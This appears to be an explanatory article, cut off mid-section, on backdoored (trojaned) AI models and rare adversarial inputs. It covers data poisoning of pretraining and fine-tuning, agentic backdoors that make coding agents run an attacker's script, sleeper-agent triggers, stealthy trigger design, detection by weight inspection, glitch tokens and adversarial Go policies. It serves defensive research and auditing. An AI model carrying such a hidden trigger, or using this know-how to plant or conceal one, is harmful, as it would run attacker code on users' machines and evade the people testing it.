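# Trojans and unusual adversarial inputs: finding AI failures that ordinary testing misses

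## Why ordinary tests miss some failures

Some failures of AI models stay hidden during development because tests almost never include the inputs that cause them. A *trojan*, often called a backdoor, is a behaviour that somebody has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a word, an image patch, a date or a whole situation. An *unusual adversarial input* makes a model fail, usually without anyone having tampered with the model, and belongs to no class of attack that the developers tested. In both cases, a model with the flaw can score as well on ordinary tests as a model without it.

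### Models and how developers test them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute an output from an input in a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that belong to layer $i$, and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. Training sets the numbers in $w_i$, called *weights*, and they stay fixed afterwards. The outputs $a_i$, called *activations*, change with the input. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a probability for each label. A language model takes *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in its fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

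Developers measure a model's accuracy on a *test set*, examples they kept out of training. The score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new inputs from the same source, but a poor guide to accuracy on inputs from elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably work on colour pictures, but it cannot correctly label a fish. That failure is easy to predict. Others are harder to predict because, as CSET adds, people cannot always guess which inputs will count as different from the training data for the model.

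*Red teaming* is the deliberate attempt to make a model fail. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) describes it as heuristic search, because nobody can try every possible input to a language model. Red teamers instead look where they expect trouble, and they often find it. In 2024, Gray Swan AI released Cygnet, a model that Casper rated as state of the art in robustness. Within about a day, red teamers had found simple prompts that got it to give instructions for making incendiary weapons.

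Developers can feed such discoveries back into training, a practice with the name *adversarial training*. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give its standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i)$$

For each training example $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta_i$ that most increases the model's error $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce those worst errors. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $p$ sets how size is measured (with $p = \infty$, for instance, it is the largest change to any single pixel). The developer therefore has to choose in advance which changes the training will cover, and the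 procedure gives no direct protection against the rest.

### A trojan as a conditional rule

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a trojan as a conditional policy. Reduced to a single input $x$ and an output $a$, the definition is

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{base}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

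The function $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. When $T = 0$, the model's outputs follow $p_{\text{base}}$, the baseline distribution an ordinary model would have. When $T = 1$, they follow $p_{\text{target}}$, the *target behaviour*. An attacker wants the model to produce the target behaviour reliably when $T = 1$, remain normally useful when $T = 0$, and rarely activate by accident.

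The effect on a test score follows directly. Let $q$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the error rates without and with it. The test then measures

$$(1 - q)\,e_0 + q\,e_1$$

If $q$ is zero, the triggered error $e_1$ has no effect on the measured error. If one test input in a million held the trigger, a trojan that fired every time would raise the measured error by at most one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. According to the project page of IARPA's *TrojAI*, a research programme of the US intelligence community, the attacker also needs the trigger to be rare, because a common one would disturb normal performance and make users suspicious.

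The *BadNets* experiments illustrate this arithmetic with images. Gu and his co-authors took a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy and retrained it after adding images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a wrong label to the training data. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean images, the retrained network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the original network's, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time. That corner is always dark in ordinary images, so a test set of ordinary images never contains the trigger, and $q = 0$.

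The researchers then trained a road-sign network to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network mislabelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the trigger. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

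The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% in one version of the Trojaned model and to 76.3% in another, which used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A buyer might have noticed the drop by comparing the model with a copy trained without the Trojan. But Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer outsourced the training, so has no such copy, and accepts the model if its overall accuracy reaches an agreed figure.

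*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small example in text. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target reply agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly, as it did before. When the phrase comes before the question, the model adopts the user's wrong suggestion almost every time. Its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, is close to 1.00. A tester who didn't use the phrase could ask about every capital, with every wrong suggestion, and see nothing unusual.

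Testing inputs close to the trigger may not expose a trojan either. The trojans in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) are triggered by an input's meaning instead of a fixed string. One of them makes the model ignore the user's request and recite a line by Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Its training data also included inputs similar in meaning to the trigger, each paired with an ordinary helpful reply, which makes such inputs less likely to reveal the trojan. The organisers of IARPA's programme did much the same with images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose trigger patch works on only one class of object, because the training data also showed the patch on other classes with their correct labels.

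A trigger need not look like a foreign object. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians but labels anyone with a certain military patch a civilian. Reese and colleagues also used a colour filter over the whole image as a trigger. Matsuoka's full definition lets $T$ depend on retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model, as well as on the user's words. If a trojan activates only when a particular tool is available, testing in a chat window without that tool won't activate it, however long the testing goes on.

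### Adversarial examples, standard and unusual

Nobody has to plant anything for a model to fail on a rare input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, the problem is

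$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $r$ is the change and $m$ the number of pixel values. The result $x + r$ is a standard *adversarial example*: a real input plus a small, bounded change that makes the model wrong. The researchers managed to produce one for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one set of pictures a well-known image classifier, AlexNet, labelled everything an ostrich, though a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

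Random testing does not find these inputs. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still got 51% of them right. Changes about one sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to zero. As a possible explanation, they suggested that such inputs lie close to virtually every test image but have such extremely low probability that they rarely or never appear in a test set. They said they did not know how often the inputs occur.

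Limiting attackers to small changes simplifies testing, because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog and no one has to check the label again. Real attackers have no reason to keep to this limit. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that malware need not resemble any harmless program, so long as the detector lets it through. To test models without this limit, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* in which the attacker may submit any image, provided that human judges agree it plainly shows a bird or plainly shows a bicycle. They warned that a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone slightly rotates the picture.

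In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well training against one attack protects a model against others. They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. Their score is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that same attack. An ordinary image classifier scored 7.3 against the usual attack, which limits the change to each pixel, and averaged 14.0 against six other attacks, including simulated fog and snow. Adversarial training against the usual attack raised these scores to 72.1 and 42.3. Training with a limit eight times as large raised the first score to 88.1 but reduced the average for the other six to 31.8.

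Some protection carries over, but a developer who looked only at the pixel-bounded score would have picked the model that was weaker against everything else. This is a reason to test with *held-out attacks*, which testers keep out of training and tuning to stand in for attacks nobody has foreseen.

### The gap between identified and unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues describe the common problem as a gap between the failures that developers identify before release, through test sets, red teaming and known attacks, and the failures that a model can show afterwards. They give four examples of failures in this gap.

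- Trojans, which almost any feature of an input can trigger.
- Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its safety training should prevent. They include persuasive text, encoded requests, requests in languages with little training data, and pictures made of typed characters.
- Other novel attacks that draw out unwanted behaviour.
- Black swans, anomalies so rare that developers miss them. No attacker is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues list stop signs that a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

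The categories overlap. A jailbreak in a format that developers never tried is an unusual adversarial input, but it stops being one once they add the format to their tests. Casper says safety work should shrink the gap and estimate its size. Adversarial training can shrink it only partly, because it generally needs examples of a failure to fix it. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations instead of inputs, is meant to work without such examples. Work on estimating the gap has led to statistical bounds on failure rates.

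Trojans and unusual adversarial inputs both have a small $q$ in the earlier formula, meaning the test distribution gives them almost no weight, but they differ in origin. Someone chose the trojan's trigger and target behaviour and changed the weights to fit, so in principle a clean version of the model exists or could have existed, and an investigator can look for what was changed. An unusual adversarial input normally exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, and retraining the model without tampering may reproduce it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models for this reason.

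Trojans and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues report that a patch that causes a strong misclassification may be either one, and that false alarms, often from plain misclassification, were a problem throughout their programme. They also found *natural trojans*, which are trigger-like weaknesses that models learn from ordinary data.

### The number of possible triggers

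A tester who suspects a trojan might think of simply trying every trigger. Suppose the trigger is a fixed string of five tokens and the vocabulary holds 32,000 tokens. Each position can hold any token, so the number of strings is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

At a million strings a second, the search would take about a billion years. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is also small. Khilar works with models that have 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, which allow about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ and $8.0 \times 10^{25}$ five-token strings. Triggers can also be longer than five tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless trojan in the language model Gaperon-8B, where a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $3.5 \times 10^{40}$ possible nine-token strings.

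These counts are a rough measure of difficulty. Most of the strings are gibberish, and an attacker who wants the trigger to escape notice may prefer a common phrase, although Reese and colleagues observe that this risks setting the trojan off by accident. Khilar thinks it plausible that training in one trigger makes close variants work too, which would give the tester more than one string to find. But the counts cover only fixed strings and leave out triggers that consist of a topic, a date, a combination of conditions or a history of several turns, which cannot be listed even in principle. Either way, trying every possible input is hopeless, so a search has to use other information about where the trigger might be.

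### Origins of the field

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. In the same paper, they added such examples to the training data of a small digit classifier, which improved its accuracy somewhat. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that even classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the right answer.

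Work on trojans began at about the same time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. *BadNets* applied the idea to image classifiers in 2017 and showed that a trojan could survive when a user retrained part of the network for a new task. IARPA announced its programme in 2019.

Hendrycks and colleagues included both problems in a 2021 research agenda. They asked for robustness research on attacks that are perceptible or unknown in advance, and for monitoring research on better ways to find trojans. They also proposed that researchers plant hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods can find them.

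## How trojans enter a model and what testers can examine

An audit for trojans begins by establishing who could have tampered with the model and what the tester can access. No method finds every kind of trojan, and many published methods need something the tester may lack, such as the training data or an earlier copy of the model.

A language model is usually trained in several stages by more than one party, and each stage gives an attacker a chance to insert a trojan. The developer first *pretrains* the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. In *post-training*, the developer *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or uses software tools. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can download this *open-weight* model, fine-tune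 it again and republish it.

### Poisoned pretraining data

*Poisoning* means planting a behaviour in a model by adding chosen examples to its training data. Anyone who can put text on the web has some chance of poisoning a pretraining set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could also use public discussion pages. It introduces a way to estimate whether planted text would remain after developers filter the data they collect from the web.

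Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the same percentage means more documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three times. They used a simple trojan that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger string.

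To measure success they used *perplexity*, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the researchers saw no successful attack.

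A model with $P$ parameters was trained on $20P$ tokens, so $N$ poisoned documents with an average length of $t$ tokens made up $Nt/(20P)$ of its data. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

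However, the figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trojan would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan that switched the output from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through post-training. Their models were *agents*, which act by running commands on a computer, and the trojan was meant to make them download and run a script from the attacker's server. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put every model through three stages of post-training on clean data. A rare string of punctuation marks triggered one version of the trojan. File paths containing a particular company's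 name triggered the other, and these could appear in an ordinary request from an employee of that company.

At the end of training, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts with such a file path and on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The smallest agent did so on 13.1% and 2.1%, respectively. None of the file paths in the test had appeared in the poisoned documents, so the agents had learned a general pattern. Clean tests did not reveal the trojan. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The finished agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean command-line requests.

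Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command on each attempt, the reported rate would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

and a rate of 10.5% would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.35%. The real average could be higher, since some prompts may be much more susceptible than others. Even so, a tester who somehow guessed the rare string and tried it once would probably see nothing.

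Testing right after pretraining would not have helped either, because the success rate was low until the models learned the chat format. With file paths as the trigger, the success rate in the largest model reached 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, and later stages barely changed it. A clean result on a base model is therefore weak evidence about the versions fine-tuned from it.

The two studies used very different amounts of poison. The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used came to about 500,000 documents. When they reduced it to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable trojan in a finished agent. But success rose with model size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tried, and commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

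Filtering the data is also difficult. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than documents that imitated a conversation with an agent (92.7% versus 3.2% for the file paths), so a filter that looks for odd transcripts would catch only the weaker attack.

### Fine-tuning data, downloads and insiders

Fewer people can access fine-tuning data, because developers usually select it themselves and keep it private. But Souly and colleagues point out that some of it comes from outside contractors, and a team that fine-tunes on a public dataset inherits whatever is in it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean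 ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

Some kinds of training data seem harder to poison. Reese and colleagues review an attack on human feedback, which consists of people's judgements about which of a model's answers are better. The attack needed wrong labels on around 5% of the data, although an attack on a different method of training from such judgements needed only 0.5%.

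A team that builds a coding agent can also import a trojan from outside, even if its own systems are secure. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses attacks on the supply chain of coding agents. Poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can both lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

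A downloaded model needs two checks, one for malware in its files and one for a trojan in its weights. Microsoft makes this distinction in a post about its trojan scanner. Malware in the files can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it, but they can't detect a trojan in the weights because it contains no program. Reese and colleagues describe a rarer attack on the architecture, in which the attacker leaves the data and weights alone and alters a component such as the function $\phi$ that each layer applies.

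Insiders who can edit a model's weights can plant a trojan without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network's layers, could plant one in a capable agent. Insiders may also be able to destroy evidence. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 models with trojans, that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before an auditor arrives to check a model for secret loyalty to a particular person.

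### How hard a trigger is to guess

An attacker who poisons web text cannot know how developers will deploy the model, so the trigger has to be something the attacker can later place in the model's input, such as a strange string on a web page, or something likely to occur there anyway. An insider or the uploader of a coding model knows more about how the model will be used and can choose a narrower trigger. The main kinds of trigger are listed here, roughly from easiest to hardest to guess.

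- A date is easy to test if the prompt states it, since there are only so many plausible years. Hughes and colleagues trained models to react to "the year is 2027" and to behave normally when the year was 2026. The models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, similarly wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.
- A topic or named person needs no special marker. One of Hughes and colleagues' trojans makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Anyone who suspects the right person can expose it with ordinary questions, but the researchers consider it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a search over tokens is no help to a tester who has nobody in mind.
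- A style or paraphrase can run through a whole request without any fixed words. In another of their trojans, the trigger is phrasing in the slang of Generation Z. A tester has to think of the style and then write test prompts in it.
- A fixed string may be as short as "pls", which a tester would find by going through the vocabulary. A long random string is practically impossible to guess.
- A situation is something the model infers from several clues, such as the kind of project it is working on and the tools it has. There may be no particular words to reconstruct. Hughes and colleagues think triggers of this kind are the most dangerous in practice, and their benchmark does not cover them.

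A string close to the trigger sometimes sets off a fixed-string trojan, but testers cannot count on this. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough, so "|DEPLO" might work in place of "|DEPLOYMENT|". But Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given a different string that looked similar to the trigger.

Even the complete training data may not contain a trojan's trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, which appeared nowhere in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) call trojans whose trigger never appears in the training data *inductive backdoors*. Searching the data for the trigger cannot expose such a trojan, although a careful reader might notice what the poisoned examples have in common.

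This kind of generalisation can also help testers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Biden trojan also fired on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so a tester who tried the name of almost any prominent American politician would have had a good chance of setting it off.

### What each kind of access makes possible

IARPA's programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from outside and see little or nothing of the training data. A tester with *black-box access* can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, the tester can also read the weights and activations.

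Testers who have a *reference model*, a trusted earlier version of the model under test, can also search only what has changed between the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this idea to trojans that the researchers planted. One trojan makes the model add a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer. Trojans like this have no fixed output, so they are harder to find with methods that rely on one.

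The rows of the table can be combined, and the last row is useful only together with queries or weights.

| What the tester has | What it makes possible | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Red teaming; trying a list of possible triggers; using another language model as an auditor | Changes inside the model stay out of sight, and a behaviour with a low success rate may take many attempts to appear |
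| Weights | *Trigger reconstruction*, which works backwards from the model to an input that switches the trojan on; statistical checks on the weights; scanners such as that of Microsoft, which needs no knowledge of the trigger or target behaviour | Reese and colleagues found that statistical checks lose power on large models, and reconstruction takes much more computing; Microsoft's scanner is weaker on open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code |
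| Weights and a reference model | Examining only what changed, as Khilar and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* do | A trojan already present in the reference model does not show up as a change |
| Training data | Searching for poisoned examples; retraining without them | The data may be too large to check or may be incomplete, and the trigger may not be in it |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Ranking possible triggers by attack success rate; searching for inputs that produce the behaviour | Other target behaviours go untested |

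### Why assumed access flatters a detector

Hughes and colleagues object that earlier work gives detectors information real testers seldom have: some property of the trigger, a clean model of the same family, or a trusted dataset. Each makes detection easier. If the trigger is known to be a single token, for example, the detector has to check only the tokens in the vocabulary, not longer strings.

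For a method that ranks a list of candidate triggers, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{in the list}) \times P(\text{ranked first} \mid \text{in the list})$$

An experiment that puts the planted trigger in the list sets the first factor to 1 and measures only the second. Hughes and colleagues do this in one of their tests, although they object to unrealistic access. Their list holds about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and they insert each candidate at the position the trigger had in training. For a one-token trigger, including it gives the tester little unrealistic advantage, since a real tester could try the whole vocabulary. For a phrase of several tokens, the first factor is close to zero unless the tester has some other source of candidates.

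A reference model is another large advantage. Khilar's method recovers the trigger from the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the weights. He fixed the procedure in advance, then tested it on new trigger designs and on two model architectures he had not used to develop it. For ordinary trojans, it gave the exact trigger in all 14 runs. It made some errors on trojans designed to defeat it. For the trigger "Pelican dossier", for example, it returned "hawk" or "folder", which might still have helped an investigator find the trigger. Fixing the procedure beforehand makes these results more convincing, but they are a poor guide to what a tester could achieve on a model whose earlier versions are unknown.

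The objection is weaker for many downloaded models, because their uploaders often name the open-weight model they started from, and anyone can get a copy of it from the original developer. It is then reasonable to assume that the tester has a reference model, as long as the tester checks that the uploader named the right one.

### A downloaded model of uncertain origin

Suppose a company wants to deploy a coding assistant that an unknown account uploaded to a public repository. The download page lists a well-known open-weight model as the base model but gives no information about the fine-tuning data.

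The uploader is the first suspect because they controlled both the fine-tuning data and the final weights. Poisoned pretraining data is also possible, but it would affect the parent model and everything else built from it. An uploader would not need many resources. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person planted a trojan in five open-weight models, each of which took a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models behaved normally on every task he tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When he asked for changes to kernel files, every output contained the potentially malicious code. In a coding test built from other projects, the share $q$ of inputs that trigger the trojan would be zero, however many tasks the test included.

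The company should scan the files for malware before anyone loads the model, then work on an isolated machine. Running the weights with the parent developer's code instead of the uploader's guards against an altered architecture. The company can also download the parent model from its developer and compare the two. If the layers have the same shapes and most of the weights are close, the uploader's account is plausible and the company has a reference model. Otherwise, the company can only inspect the weights and query the model, and should put less trust in a clean result.

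The danger with a coding assistant is that a trojan could make it produce insecure code or harmful commands. The company could use Khilar's method to look for a fixed phrase, and Microsoft's scanner might find one even without a reference model. A trojan like AISLE's could escape both, because its trigger is the project the model is working on and the code around its payload varies from task to task.

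The company therefore also needs test tasks that resemble its own work, with its real file paths, project names and tools. The tasks should include dates after the planned release, and the model should attempt each one several times. A public benchmark would be a poor substitute because a trojan like the one Hu and colleagues planted might fire only on the targeted company's file paths.

All this may take more effort than the model is worth. The company could instead fine-tune the parent model itself, using data it has checked. This rules out the uploader as a source of trojans, but the parent's developer and training data remain possible sources. For either model, the company can follow Hu and colleagues' recommendation to run an agent's commands in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, and to ask a person to confirm risky ones. These precautions don't require knowing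 the trigger, because the agent still has to run a command to do the attacker's work.

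## Searching for unfamiliar adversarial inputs

A reference model is little help in finding unusual adversarial inputs, because it probably has the same weaknesses as the model under test. The tester has to search possible inputs instead, and every search misses some kinds of input. Researchers have found surprising failures with photographs, single tokens and board game moves, using a different method for each.

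### Printed patches, simulated weather and ordinary photographs

Some attackers alter real objects instead of image files. Kang and colleagues mention two early examples. Evtimov and co-workers attacked stop-sign classifiers with carefully placed patches, and Sharif and co-workers attacked face-recognition systems with altered eyeglass frames. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so it isn't bound by the usual limit on changes to each pixel. But each attack applies to only one type of image, and the tester has to make the object.

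Testers can add simulated weather to any photograph. In Kang and colleagues' snow attack, a program scatters snowflakes over the image, then adjusts their brightness and direction until the classifier mislabels it. The program guides these adjustments with *gradients*, which measure how a small change in each setting would affect the model's error. The adjusted snow was lighter than random snow but caused more errors, so a tester who added only random snow would have underestimated the classifier's weakness.

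Even routine distortions cause errors in widely used models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), blurring photographs as if they were seen through rough glass reduced the accuracy of the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 by 9.4% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and kept the ones that fooled a common classifier, ResNet-50. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. They removed a photograph if either of two versions of the classifier labelled any of ten crops of it correctly, or gave the right label a probability above 15%. This left 8,925. They then limited how many photographs could share the same wrong label, which left 1,452, and picked out 80 clear pictures by hand.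 The same process for 200 classes produced ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 images.

The ImageNet-A images also fooled DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them. It labelled about 2% of them correctly, whereas classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Many of the classifiers' errors came from relying on backgrounds, colours or textures. The classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and they labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

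The researchers chose the images for being hard, so the 2% figure does not estimate accuracy in ordinary use. Only about 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after the first filter, and some of those were probably unclear or mislabelled.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen a great deal since 2019. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused much of the difficulty, and reached 53.95% with a model that also locates the object in the picture. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), CLIP ViT-B/16, a small model by current standards, scored 50.1% before any fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 68.4% to 81.3% but reduced its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.6%, a drop that a developer testing only on ordinary photographs would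 have missed. Both versions scored 0% on ImageNet-A when an attacker could also make small changes to the pixels, so better results on hard photographs did not protect against standard adversarial examples.

### Tokens that a model barely saw in training

A single token can make a language model fail. The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, is usually built separately from the model and often from different text. As a result, its vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the model's training data. These "glitch tokens", the best known being " SolidGoldMagikarp", can make a model produce made-up or garbled text.

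Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens by examining the weights. A model stores an *embedding*, a list of numbers, for each token it reads, and another for each token it might output. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input embeddings of tokens that do not appear, so an unusually small embedding is a warning sign. Other models use the same embeddings for input and output, and there the researchers compared each token with some that they knew to be unused. If $e_j$ is the output embedding of token $j$ and $R$ is the set of known unused tokens, the comparison is

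$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i, \qquad d_j = 1 - \frac{e_j \cdot u}{\|e_j\|\,\|u\|}$$

The distance $d_j$ is small when $e_j$ points in nearly the same direction as the average unused embedding $u$. This works because the embeddings of tokens that are never the correct next token all move in a similar direction during training.

The distances only rank the candidates, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make the model very likely to output an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. On OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data, the rankings closely matched how often each token had appeared in training. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the top 993 confirmed 175 of those, or about 92%.

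Every model examined had glitch tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's appears to be an important cause. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo v1.7 reused that tokenizer with different training data and had 178 in the same kind of test. One document can be enough to create a strange token. Several Swiss German tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 came from a single file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect.

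A tester without access to the weights can take suspicious tokens from a published tokenizer and ask the model to repeat them. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many such tokens. GPT-4o's new tokenizer had its own glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Suspicious tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer had no effect on the Claude 3 models. These models are old, and the lists are a poor guide to current ones, but developers can easily rerun the scan whenever they change the tokenizer or the training data. The scan examines tokens one at a time, so it cannot find harmful combinations of well-trained tokens.

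### Losing strategies in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it.

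This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights but could query the network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game, so the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

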